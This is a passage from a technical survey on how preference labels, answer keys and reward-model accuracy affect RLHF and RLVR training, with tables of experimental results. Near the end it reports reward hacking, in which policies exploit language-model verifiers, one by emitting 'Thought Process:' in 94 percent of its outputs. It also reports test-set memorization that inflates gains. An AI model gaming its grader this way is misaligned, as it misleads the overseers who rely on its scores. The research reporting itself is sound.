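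Liu and colleagues came closer to changing only the labels. They asked GPT-4 four times which answer in each HH-RLHF pair was better, ignoring the original label, and kept the pairs where at least three of the four replies agreed. They removed about 3,600 of the 76,256 training pairs, most because GPT-4 was evenly split and the rest because the chosen answer was toxic, an answer was empty or the two answers were identical. In 20,938 (29 percent) of the remaining pairs, GPT-4 preferred the answer originally labeled as rejected. The cleaned dataset keeps these pairs, apparently with the label reversed.

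The team then ran DPO on the original and the cleaned data with the same settings, using two policies, Pythia with 2.8 billion parameters and LLaMA with 7 billion. They scored the results with Starling-34B, a separate reward model. The cleaned data raised the average score in all six comparisons, by 0.3 to 0.8 points. If Starling's scores follow the Bradley–Terry model, a response with a lead of that size would be preferred 57 to 69 percent of the time.

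About 95 percent of the prompts and answers stayed the same, so most of the gain probably came from the labels. The gain is modest, given that more than a quarter of the labels were reversed. It is less certain that the gain reflects better answers, because no human judged these DPO policies. Liu's team found reasonable agreement between Starling-34B and human scores in another test. However, a reward model may share some of GPT-4's preferences, and training on GPT-4's choices would then raise the reward model's scores even where people saw no improvement.

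### Filtering prompts and disputed labels

A newer study, *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), used standard benchmarks and more recent models. It trained eight models with DPO on five public preference datasets, keeping the training settings fixed for each model. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model rated the quality and difficulty of every prompt and sorted the prompts by task. A separate reward model scored both answers in each pair. In four of the datasets, its scores matched the labels on only 70 to 80 percent of pairs.

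The researchers first removed the disputed pairs from each dataset and retrained two of the models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The average over 14 benchmarks rose in all ten cases, by 0.5 to 1.5 points. The choice among the five unfiltered datasets made a larger difference, 3.8 points for Llama and 2.5 for Qwen. As with the filtered HH-RLHF data of Zhang and colleagues, the gains from filtering may not come entirely from the labels. A cleaner test would have kept the disputed pairs and reversed their labels.

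They then combined all five datasets into a new one, UltraMix, using filters for prompt quality, task and disputed labels. UltraMix has 30 percent fewer pairs than TuluDPO, the best of the original datasets, and gave better averages on all eight models. The team also left out some of the filters to see what each contributed:

| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (the model after SFT) | 50.09 | 56.55 |
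| TuluDPO, unfiltered | 53.96 | 59.56 |
| Five datasets, label filter only | 51.74 | 57.77 |
| Five datasets, prompt-quality filter only | 53.29 | 58.18 |
| Five datasets, prompt-quality and task filters | 52.86 | 58.79 |
| Five datasets, all filters (UltraMix) | 56.04 | 62.05 |

Neither the label filter nor the prompt-quality filter beat TuluDPO on its own. Adding the label filter to the prompt and task filters raised the average by 3.2 points for Llama and 3.3 for Qwen. Adding the prompt and task filters to the label filter raised it by 4.3 points for both models. On these figures, the prompt and task filters together contributed slightly more than the label filter, but most of the benefit appeared only when Djuhera and colleagues combined all three.

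The table doesn't include a run on all five datasets without any filter, which is needed to measure this dependence. If the label filter helped Llama as much by itself as it did in combination, Llama would have scored 48.6 after training on the unfiltered data, below its 50.1 before DPO. Qwen would have scored 54.5, compared with 56.6 before DPO. But each of the five datasets improved both models when used alone, so all five together would probably have improved them too. Removing disputed labels therefore seems to help more when the prompts and tasks are already well chosen.

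This comparison still doesn't fully separate feedback quality from training data quality. The reward model used to filter labels also set a minimum score for the chosen answers in UltraMix, so it selected for answer quality too. Prompts with lower quality ratings can add useful variety. In the last step of building UltraMix, the team added 3,000 pairs from underrepresented tasks and accepted prompts rated only "average". These pairs raised Llama's average score from 55.36 to 56.04 and Qwen's from 61.62 to 62.05.

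### What a fair comparison would need

A limited search found no newer study that varies prompts, answers and labels independently in one experiment. Researchers usually vary only one. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, a 2025 paper on where DPO's training answers come from, assumes an error-free reward. Zhang and colleagues flipped labels but kept the prompts and answers fixed. Effects from separate experiments are hard to compare because the models, tests and degree of data degradation differ.

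A factorial experiment would solve much of this by training on every combination. Let Y(p, a, l) be the true quality of a policy trained with prompts p, stored answers a and labels l, where each is either good (1) or poor (0). That makes eight combinations, and the average effect of better labels is

$$\bar E_{\text{labels}}=\frac{1}{4}\sum_{p,a}\big[\,Y(p,a,1)-Y(p,a,0)\,\big]$$

The sum covers the four combinations of prompt quality and answer quality. An experiment that changes only the labels measures one of the four differences, usually the one with good prompts and good answers. If the four differences vary widely, the value of better labels depends on the rest of the data, so the average is less useful than the individual differences.

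Changing one ingredient without changing another is hard. Djuhera and colleagues found that better prompts tend to come with higher-scoring chosen answers, and *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) reports that better prompts raise the scores of both the best and the worst answers a model samples. An experimenter would therefore have to match the answers to good and poor prompts by score, or else count the improvement in answers as part of the benefit of better prompts. The experimenter should take labels from a trusted judge and then introduce errors, because human or AI raters would make more mistakes on pairs whose answers are similar in quality. Poor material should replace good material instead of adding to it, so that every dataset has the same number of pairs.

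The experimenter must also decide how much damage to one ingredient is comparable to damage to another. Equal error rates can do unequal harm, so testing several levels of each would be more useful than matching the rates. These should include levels found in real datasets, such as labels that disagree with a reward model's scores on 20 to 30 percent of pairs. The label errors should include systematic ones, since evenly scattered flips tend to do the least harm. Another option is to spend the same amount of money improving each ingredient, which is closer to the choice a developer faces.

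Each combination of ingredients also needs its own tuning. Ivison's team found that a weaker KL penalty suited their 70-billion-parameter reward models but not the smaller ones. In a longer run, the AlpacaEval 2 score kept rising through three passes over the prompts, while GSM8K peaked after one pass and instruction following on another test peaked after half a pass. Stopping every run at the same point would favor some ingredients and some skills over others.

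Finally, each combination needs several runs. The two averages of 62.2 and 61.7 suggest a standard deviation of about 0.35 points between runs, though two results give only a very rough estimate. With that standard deviation, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of 0.5 points. Five runs of each of the eight combinations would give 20 runs with good labels and 20 with poor ones, and the standard error of the average label effect would be 0.11 points. The same 40 runs would measure the effects of prompts and answers equally precisely.

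This is feasible with DPO. Djuhera and colleagues report 11 GPU hours for training an 8-billion-parameter model on TuluDPO, so 40 such runs would take about 440 GPU hours. PPO requires much more compute. Ivison's team needed about 10 hours to train a 13-billion-parameter reward model and three days to train the policy, on as many as 256 of Google's TPU chips. Forty such runs, each with a new reward model, would occupy the same hardware for about four and a half months.

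## Whether training survives wrong answer keys and meaningless rewards

Researchers can run a simpler experiment than a full factorial one by making the reward as bad as possible and seeing what the policy still learns. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found that a popular model improved greatly when trained with either random rewards or an answer key full of wrong answers. If a policy becomes whatever its reward favors, random rewards should have taught the model nothing, and the wrong answers should have made it worse. Other researchers have since disputed what those gains mean, and Zhu and Kang have challenged the result for wrong answer keys.

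### Large gains from random rewards

Shao's team used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen specialized in mathematics, for 300 steps. They changed only the rule for giving a reward of 1. Before training, the model solved 49.4 percent of MATH-500.

| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's most common answer in 64 samples taken before training | 27.1 |
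| A wrong answer, using only problems where the most common answer was wrong | 24.1 |
| Chance: every rollout had a 50 percent probability | 21.4 |
| Any answer inside a box | 13.8 |

Random rewards have a J of zero, so the formula from Rad's team predicts no systematic change. Yet they produced nearly three-quarters of the gain from correct rewards. GRPO compares each reward with the group's mean, so if most of the rewarded answers are correct, most of the penalized ones are too. Rewarding mostly correct answers therefore can't explain the gain by itself.

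The effect was largely confined to Qwen models. With random rewards or wrong answers, Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed level or got worse, and the two OLMo models made large gains only with correct rewards. Qwen's gains were also smaller on new problems. On AIME 2024, random rewards added 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for correct ones. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than any of the models, rewards not based on the correct answer changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points, and correct rewards did clearly better.

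### Clipping and the habit of writing code

Shao and colleagues argue that random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by amplifying a useful habit it already had, writing Python code in its answers. Before this training, the model wrote code in 65 percent of its answers to MATH-500 and predicted the output, since it could not run the code. It was right 60.9 percent of the time with code and 28.0 percent without. Under random rewards, the share of answers with code rose to 95.6 percent. If both accuracy rates had stayed the same, this increase would have added about 10 percentage points to overall accuracy, roughly half of the gain.

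The researchers also tested the habit directly by making the untrained model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised its score from 49.4 to 64.4 percent. The same opening reduced the score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8 to 15.2 percent. Rewarding any answer that contained the word "python" also improved the Qwen2.5-Math models, whereas accepting wrong answers with that word had ruined two other models in the arithmetic experiments by Egashira's team. The difference fits that team's idea of conditional advantage, because code usually accompanied better answers in the Qwen2.5-Math models and worse answers in the arithmetic experiments.

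Qwen's use of code can't explain all of its gains from rewards for wrong answers. When Shao's team rewarded wrong answers only if they contained no Python, Qwen gained as much on MATH-500 as it had without that restriction, though it gained less on harder tests.

Clipping is the proposed explanation for how random rewards favor a habit. The upward and downward pushes these rewards give a token cancel out on average. Clipping blocks upward pushes once the token's probability has risen by a set proportion, often 20 percent, since the policy sampled the rollouts, and it blocks downward pushes after a fall of the same proportion. Beyond either limit, only pushes back toward the old probability still count, so clipping tends to return the token to that probability.

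In an example from *Reasoning or Memorization?*, a token with a probability of 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, and clipping has little overall effect on it. A token with a probability of 0.85 has limits of 0.68 and 1.02. No probability can reach 1.02, so clipping only corrects upward, and a token that was already likely tends to become more likely. This doesn't contradict the formula from Rad's team, which assumes steps too small to reach the limits.

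When Shao and colleagues prevented clipping in three different ways, random rewards did not reliably improve performance over 650 steps. Individual runs varied widely, and some improved by chance. In the first version of the paper, they left open exactly how random rewards could produce gains. In the February 2026 revision, they present clipping as the explanation and write that such gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

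A low starting score may also make the gains look larger. *Reasoning or Memorization?* reports that Qwen's base models did much worse on MATH-500 with the official chat template, the standard formatting for conversations, than without it. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain from RL only brought it up to its score without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu criticize *Spurious Rewards* and other papers on similar grounds. They argue that RL should at least beat what better prompting can achieve without any training, such as showing the model a few solved examples.

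### Test problems in the pretraining data

*Reasoning or Memorization?* proposes instead that Qwen had seen the test. The researchers gave models the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6 percent of the problems and answered 53.6 percent correctly from the partial text. The corresponding figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8 and 2.4 percent. On LiveMathBench, a newer test, neither model completed any problem exactly, and Qwen answered only 2 percent correctly.

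This is strong evidence that MATH-500 problems were in Qwen's pretraining data. It also complements the clipping explanation, because the tokens of a memorized answer already have high probabilities and clipping raises them further. The answers also changed less under random rewards than under correct ones, as one would expect if random rewards mainly helped the model recall memorized answers.

The researchers tested the idea by generating arithmetic problems with random numbers, which no model could have memorized. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of these problems and tested it on 300 others. With correct rewards, its score rose steadily and eventually exceeded the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Training with random rewards was unstable and produced no reliable gain, and reversed rewards quickly ruined the model.

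The comparison changes more than whether the model had seen the problems. Long calculations require different skills from competition mathematics, so a habit that helps on MATH-500 may not help with them. The correct reward also gave partial credit for close answers, because exact matches were too rare to learn from. This objection applies less to the AIME 2025 results, since those problems resemble the older ones, but 30 questions are too few to measure a small gain.

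*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for the effect inside the model and identifies layers that appear to switch the model from reasoning to recall. In these tests, it counts a question as leaked if the model answered it wrongly before training and correctly afterward. That rule assumes part of the conclusion, since better reasoning or formatting after training could also turn a wrong answer into a correct one.

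### Gains outside the Qwen family

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute both explanations. They derive an upper bound on the effect of clipping and conclude that, under random rewards, it contains no meaningful learning signal. In their account, clipping instead lowers the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its answers are. The usual approximation for the change in entropy after one update is

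$$\Delta H \approx -\operatorname{Cov}\big(\log \pi(y\mid x),\, A(x,y)\big)$$

where A is the advantage. Random advantages are unrelated to how likely an answer was, so the covariance is zero and entropy should stay constant. In Chen and colleagues' experiments it didn't, and they attribute the difference mainly to clipping, which the approximation leaves out.

Lower entropy doesn't guarantee better answers. Suppose a policy solves one problem 60 percent of the time, and on another gives the right answer 40 percent of the time and the same wrong answer 50 percent of the time. If it comes to always give its most common answer to each, it will always solve the first problem and never the second. Chen's team therefore proposes a separate model of how random rewards diverge from correct ones to explain when training helps.

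Chen and colleagues also report gains from random rewards on Llama models and on QwQ, a reasoning model from the Qwen developers. If the Llama gains are real, Qwen's memorization of problems can't fully explain why random rewards help. But Shao and colleagues saw little or no benefit on Llama, and Chen and colleagues cite Oertell and colleagues (2025), who found that random rewards gave no consistent improvement and sometimes did harm. Most of the new experiments also use MATH-500.

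Gupta and Joshi consider the question still open, because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models. For Qwen on MATH-500, the explanation with the best direct evidence is that the model had memorized test problems. Whichever of the three explanations is correct, a developer can check for the effect by running a control with random rewards, as the conference summary of *Spurious Rewards* recommends. If random rewards produce most of a method's gain, a high score is weak evidence that the feedback was good.

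### Answer keys that are really wrong

Random rewards don't depend on the answer key, so none of this explains why rewarding wrong answers added 24.1 points. Shao and colleagues suggested that wrong labels are often close to the truth, so the policy gets rewards for mostly sound reasoning. Wrong labels may also teach formatting, since a rollout earns a reward only if the verifier can read its answer.

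Zhu and Kang looked for a simpler reason and found that some of the labels treated as wrong were correct. They checked 20 examples from the same dataset by hand, and eight had correct labels. In some cases the problem had several valid answers and the original key listed only one. In others the verifier had failed to match the same answer written in another form.

They then checked the whole dataset. GPT-5 Pro listed the valid answers to each problem, and a program compared the supposedly wrong labels with that list. GPT-5 judged the labels that still appeared wrong. Zhu and Kang inspected 100 of its judgements, added the errors they found to its instructions and ran it again. A second sample of 100 contained no errors, which puts the error rate below about 3 percent with 95 percent confidence. The procedure removed 16.4 percent of the dataset and left 12,769 problems. If 16.4 percent of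 the labels were in fact correct, a random sample of 20 would contain eight or more correct labels only about 1 percent of the time, so the first sample was either very unusual or judged by a different standard.

Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on the remaining wrong labels. The policy scored lower than one trained on correct labels, by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 on AIME and 8.5 on AMC, another mathematics competition. It did no better than a policy rewarded only for putting an answer in a box, and several points worse on some tests. In the earlier study, training on wrong labels had scored 10 points higher than training with this format reward.

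The damage increased steadily with the share of wrong labels, from an average of 1.5 points at 10 percent to 9.8 points at 100 percent. Wrong labels also reduced the range of problems the model could solve. The policy trained with wrong labels did better than the untrained model with a single attempt, but worse with several, by up to 6.1 points. The policy trained with correct labels did better at every number of attempts tested. Answers on AIME averaged 932 tokens with wrong labels, compared with 1,343 with correct ones.

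These results show that wrong labels hurt performance, but they don't fully explain the earlier finding. Shao and colleagues found a gap of 5 points between correct and wrong labels on MATH-500, compared with 9 here. If the damage grows evenly with the share of wrong labels, making 16.4 percent of them correct would narrow the gap by only about 1.5 points. Training length may explain some of the rest. Zhu and Kang trained for about 600 steps, twice as long as Shao and colleagues, and their policy peaked near step 200 and then declined.

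### Why shared mistakes can be worse than coin flips

The wrong labels in these experiments were answers that Qwen2.5-Math-7B itself had given, so the policy was likely to give them again. Suppose that 30 percent of its rollouts for one problem give the correct answer, 50 percent make one common mistake and 20 percent give various other wrong answers. The table shows how far the average reward for each kind of answer is above or below the group's mean, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

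| What decides the reward | Correct answer | Common mistake | Other wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct key | +0.70 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| Correct key, with 30 percent of verdicts flipped at random | +0.28 | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| A coin flip | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The common mistake as the key | −0.50 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| A wrong number that no rollout gives | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Random flips weaken the signal or, at worst, remove it. But when the key contains the common mistake, the policy learns to make that mistake more often. J for this problem is −0.71 because the verifier rejects every correct answer and accepts five out of seven wrong ones. The same mistake also recurs on every pass through the data. Zhu and Kang therefore consider the random flips used by Lv's team a poor model of real verifiers.

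Training a policy on wrong labels taken from its own answers led to what one paper calls a "confirmation bias loop". The policy's average reward during training was 149 percent higher than with correct labels, and its entropy was 9 percent lower. The higher reward is partly expected, because the policy was rewarded for repeating the model's own answers. The lower entropy is better evidence that the policy was concentrating on answers it already tended to give and trying fewer alternatives.

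One likely reason such a policy doesn't collapse is that a mistake on one problem rarely carries over to another, while the habit of finishing with a readable answer helps on all of them. This would explain why wrong labels did about as well as the format reward.

A wrong key therefore does more harm the more often the policy gives that same wrong answer. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that used the policy's most common answers as the key. At the start, only 37 percent of these labels were correct, but 92 percent of the rewards were. The policy's wrong answers varied so much that they seldom matched a wrong label, so the verifier correctly rejected most of them.

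Arbitrary labels did the most damage, which doesn't follow from the table. Zhu and Kang also trained with random numbers as the answer key, for example whole numbers from 1 to 1,000. Most groups should then have produced no update, but the policy ended up 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model. Chance matches may be responsible. With 16 rollouts per group, a single match has an advantage of 3.9. Only whole numbers in the right range can match, so a random key can still consistently favor one kind of answer, and the policy may have learned to give such numbers whatever the question.

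The evidence that shared mistakes do more harm than flips is also less clear than the reasoning. Zhu and Kang's policies lost a little over 3 points on MATH-500 when half the labels were wrong. Lv's team saw a similar drop, 3.8 points, after reversing the rewards for 40 percent of questions. The two teams used different models and algorithms, so a fair comparison would need to test both kinds of error at the same rate in one setup.

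### Human errors in database queries

Real answer keys contain human mistakes, which may differ from the model's. Zhu and Kang studied such mistakes in BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into SQL, the language of database queries. The policy writes a query and earns a reward of 1 if the query returns the same results as the stored one. For 600 randomly chosen training items, one researcher proposed corrections and a second checked them. They found that 372 items, or 62 percent, needed correcting.

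They then trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on both versions of the 600 items. To keep errors in the test from distorting the results, they used a test set in which another group had corrected about a third of the items. Every model did worse after training on the original items, by 5.7 to 12.1 points. An algorithm designed to correct for noise did not reliably recover the loss.

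This is better evidence about practice than the mathematics experiments, because the errors are real and the models come from several families. It doesn't show whether the wrong queries misled the policy or just wasted training. Because 62 percent of the items were faulty, only 228 could be relied on to give sound rewards, and training on those alone would help separate the two effects. If some corrections also changed how questions were worded, part of the improvement would come from better prompts.

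### What each view can claim

Zhu and Kang present these results as evidence that data quality matters. But wrong reference answers affect the policy only through the reward, so people who consider feedback more important can attribute the performance losses to wrong feedback. They can also point out that correct rewards increased the number of problems the model could solve in several attempts, an increase Yue's team had not found with RL.

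Those who consider data more important than feedback can reply that the dataset was at fault, since a better verifier would still have compared answers with the same wrong key. The random-reward experiments are stronger evidence for their view, because pretraining largely determined whether a meaningless reward improved a model. Adding a single sentence to the prompt raised Qwen's score by 15 points, compared with 29 points from training with correct rewards.

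On the view that the kind of error determines whether training still works, the answer key's error rate is a poor guide to the reward's error rate, which also depends on which answers the policy tends to give.

Feedback errors can considerably hurt performance, as wrong labels lowered the MATH-500 score by 9 points. These experiments don't provide a comparable figure for poor prompts or example answers.

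## Whether a more accurate reward model trains a better policy

Experiments only partly support the idea that a more accurate reward model trains a better policy. Many developers choose reward models on that assumption. It seems to follow from the effect of wrong answer keys, which hurt the policy because they made the reward less accurate.

Accuracy here means the share of answer pairs in which the reward model gives the better answer the higher score. The original RewardBench has 2,985 prompts, each with one better and one worse answer. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a harder version, *RewardBench 2*, with 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished requests from real users. On most of the test, the reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four, so random guessing is right 25 percent of the time instead of 50. Leading reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench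 2 than on the original.

One part of the new test also measures the gaps between scores. For example, the prompt "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven correct answers. A reward model earns credit for scoring all of them above every wrong answer, and for keeping the gap between correct and wrong answers larger than the spread among the correct ones.

Accuracy should matter most in best-of-n sampling, which uses only the order of the scores. Malik's team had an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model write 16 answers to each prompt from seven standard benchmarks, then selected the answer that each of 113 reward models scored highest. The reward models' RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the selected answers. In RL, the size of the gaps between scores also matters, and the answers change during training.

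### Accuracy and reward variance

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied the size of these gaps in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* They define accuracy on a prompt x as the chance that the reward model r orders two answers y and y′ in the same way as the true reward r*:

$$\text{acc}(r)=\Pr\big[\operatorname{sign}(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))=\operatorname{sign}(r^*(x,y)-r^*(x,y'))\big]$$

They compare this with the *reward variance*, which measures how far apart the scores of the policy's own answers are:

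$$\operatorname{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

Accuracy depends only on whether the reward model ranks answers in the right order, while variance depends on how far apart their rewards are, even if the order is wrong. Variance also depends on the policy, because an answer that the policy rarely gives contributes little to it.

In the following example, a policy chooses among three answers. C is the best and A the worst.

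| Answer | Policy's probability | Score from the accurate reward model | Score from the less accurate reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.01 | 1 |
| C | 0.01 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Reward variance | | 0.010 | 0.249 |

The accurate reward model hardly distinguishes the two answers that the policy almost always gives. Suppose that the true rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1, and that the policy has one adjustable number for each answer. With exact gradients and no KL penalty, the less accurate reward model at first raises the true reward 83 times as fast as the accurate one. By the time the policy trained with the less accurate model gives B in about 90 percent of its answers, its average true reward has risen from 0.26 to about 0.45, while the average with the accurate model has barely moved.

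Longer training reverses the result. The less accurate reward model ranks B highest, so the policy trained on it eventually always gives B and never exceeds a true reward of 0.5. The policy trained on the accurate reward model takes about ten times as long to pass that level, but then learns C. Developers often keep RLHF runs short to avoid over-optimization, so the less accurate reward model may look better in practice.

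Razin and colleagues prove a general limit on speed. If T is the training time needed to raise the expected reward by a chosen amount, then

$$T \;\ge\; c\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\operatorname{Var}_{y\sim\pi_0}[r(x,y)]\Big)^{-1/3}$$

where π₀ is the starting policy and c depends on the chosen amount, the network, the answer length and the KL penalty. The limit applies to the true reward as well as to the reward model's own score. When the variance is low, the gradient is small, and the proof shows that it can't grow quickly either. The cube root makes this a loose limit. In the example, the variances differ by a factor of 25, which changes the minimum time by a factor of only 2.9.

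They also prove that for any starting policy, some perfectly accurate reward model makes training arbitrarily slow, while another that misranks almost every pair of answers makes it much faster. The slow one gives nearly equal scores to all the answers that the policy is likely to produce. The fast one scores a single good answer far above the rest, which it can rank in completely the wrong order. The proof covers only simplified policies like the one in the example. It shows that accuracy can't guarantee fast learning, but not that accurate reward models usually make training slow.

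### Tests on language models

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues treated the scores of ArmoRM, a public reward model, as the true rewards. They relabeled part of the UltraFeedback dataset with these scores and trained five reward models, replacing from none to all of the dataset's answer pairs with pairs from the policy. They made a sixth by compressing the gaps between ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. They rescaled all the reward models to a comparable range.

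| Reward model | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 |
| Trained on half of each | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.555 |
| Trained on UltraFeedback answers | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 |
| ArmoRM, compressed scores | 100% | 100% | 0.111 |
| ArmoRM | 100% | 100% | 0.256 |

The researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with RLOO, an algorithm that compares each rollout with the others for the same prompt, as GRPO does, but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The compressed version of ArmoRM raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, one of the less accurate models raised the true reward more than ArmoRM itself did, although ArmoRM's scores were the true reward. With longer training,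 the true reward leveled off sooner under the less accurate models and sometimes fell.

After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. The second correlation was negative partly because the experiment included a reward model built to have perfect accuracy and low variance. Among the five ordinary reward models, accuracy on the policy's answers rose with variance, so comparing those five can't show which of the two mattered. Accuracy on the policy's own answers may still be a good guide for choosing among ordinary reward models. Accuracy on other models' answers was a poor guide, since it was highest for the reward model with the lowest variance of the five.

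High reward variance isn't enough either. In another experiment, Razin's team trained several Pythia and Llama policies of up to 3 billion parameters with four public reward models of 2 to 8 billion. Different policies did best with different reward models. One of the 2-billion-parameter reward models had the lowest RewardBench score, 65.4, and the highest variance for every policy. Policies trained with it learned to score highly on it, but their true reward didn't rise as much, because many of the gaps between its scores favored the worse response.

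### What GRPO's division changes

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group, so multiplying every score by the same number has no effect. If the compressed scores had been ArmoRM's scores divided by ten, GRPO would have undone the compression. In the three-answer example with very large groups, the division reduces the initial speed advantage of the less accurate reward model from 83 to about 17. Some of the gap remains because C's high score accounts for most of the standard deviation, so the difference between A and B is still small after the division.

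The result changes again with groups of eight rollouts, because 92 percent of the groups don't contain C. In a group with four A's and four B's, the accurate reward model gives scores of 0 and 0.01, and the less accurate one gives 0 and 1. After the division, the advantages are −1 and +1 in both cases, so the two reward models produce identical updates in most groups. When C does appear, for instance with four A's and three B's, its advantage is 2.65 with the accurate reward model and 0.84 with the other. The accurate reward model therefore trains the policy to prefer B to A almost as fast as the less accurate one does, and also to prefer C to both.

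The drawback is that GRPO gives a reward gap of 0.01 as much weight as a gap of 1. If the small gap is only noise, the policy trains on that noise at full strength. Razin and colleagues give a similar warning about multiplying rewards to increase their variance, and in their preliminary tests the multiplication didn't change the overall pattern. Low variance remains a problem in versions of GRPO that don't divide by the standard deviation, such as Dr. GRPO, which Gupta and Joshi describe in their survey. Because of low variance, the policy also learns little in RLVR from prompts that are too easy or too hard, even with a perfect verifier.

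### From benchmark scores to trained policies

*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reported that moderately accurate reward models trained better policies than the most accurate ones. The researchers used PPO to train T5 models, all with fewer than a billion parameters, to write long answers to factual questions. The reward models judged relevance, factuality or completeness. The researchers attribute the result to more stable training and less overfitting.

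This is weak evidence against the idea that a more accurate reward model trains a better policy. Other reward models graded the policies, and they were only 70 to 78 percent accurate, about the same as the most accurate ones tested. The team also picked the best result across many reward models and stages of training, and chance can easily make one of middling accuracy come out best. Reward variance offers a partial explanation, since the reward models that trained the best policies gave more varied scores than the most accurate ones on relevance and completeness, but less varied scores on factuality.

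*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) also reported that, among top reward models, higher RewardBench scores tended to go with worse RLHF results. Malik and colleagues tested how scores on their new benchmark relate to RLHF results by training the same 8-billion-parameter Tulu policy with 17 reward models. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before PPO. The best-of-16 column averages a different set of tasks, so scores are comparable only within a column.

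| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine from the policy's model family, with matching prompts | 49.8 to 68.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Deliberately bad, trained on flipped labels | 42.0 | 49.8 | 56.4 |
| Deliberately bad, trained on flipped labels | 21.9 | 39.7 | 54.2 |
| Deliberately bad, trained on flipped labels | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| Three built from Llama 8B Instruct | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |
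| Two trained on different prompts | 65.6 to 66.7 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |

Differences in accuracy clearly matter among the least accurate reward models. One that scored close to chance left the policy's performance about the same, and one far below chance made it much worse. Among the nine well-matched reward models, however, a 19-point difference in benchmark score had almost no effect on the policy, and the best policy came from the reward model with the second-lowest score. Ivison and colleagues had found a similarly weak effect. Malik's team reported the best checkpoint from each run, which could hide an advantage of accurate reward models if their main benefit is to delay over-optimization.

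The three Llama-based reward models had the highest benchmark scores, but the policies trained with them gained little. These three were also the best of all 17 reward models at picking from 16 of the starting policy's answers, so poor ranking of those answers can't be the reason. They may have given the policy's usual answers scores that were too close together, or the policy may have moved toward answers that they overrated. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a top reward model's training recipe to a model from their own policy's family, instead of using the finished reward model.

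### Accuracy in verifiers

Accuracy should be easier to interpret for verifiers, which give a verdict on each answer. For *VerifyBench*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) collected 2,000 human-checked answers, half of which were correct. They then used several verifiers to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, language-model judges with an accuracy of 81 percent or less made the policy worse, and judges with 92 percent or more improved it.

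This result supports accuracy less strongly than it seems to, because the harm is larger than random errors would cause. Half the answers are correct, so J equals twice the accuracy minus 1, or 0.62 for the judge with 81 percent accuracy. According to the formula from Rad's team, random errors at that level should slow learning without reversing it. The judge probably made systematic errors, or it was less accurate on the policy's answers than on the test. There were also too few judges to tell where between 81 and 92 percent accuracy the effect changes direction.

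Higher accuracy can also bring very little benefit. xVerify, a language model trained to check answers, scores 82.5 to 92.0 percent on VerifyBench depending on the version, while the rule-based checker Math-Verify scores 67.0 percent. Yet Gupta and Joshi report that using xVerify as the reward improved the policy by only 0.8 points over Math-Verify. One likely reason is that the policy learned to put its answers in the box that Math-Verify looks for, which avoids some false rejections. Math-Verify was therefore probably more accurate during training than on VerifyBench.

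A better verifier helps more when answers are hard to compare. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with Math-Verify and with two language-model verifiers, on two sets of problems. A strong verifier mattered much more on the set whose answers were harder to check. A policy can learn to write its answer in a box, but it can't easily avoid errors that occur when the verifier fails to match two complicated but equivalent formulas.

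Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *From Accuracy to Robustness* that when rule-based checkers rejected correct answers, the harm grew as the policy became stronger. Language-model verifiers were much more accurate on a fixed set of answers, but policies learned to exploit them during RL, especially after the verifiers had been fine-tuned for the task. In one case described by Gupta and Joshi, 94 percent of a policy's outputs became "Thought Process:", a phrase that its judge accepted but that an accuracy test made of ordinary answers would hardly ever include.

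### What else makes feedback good

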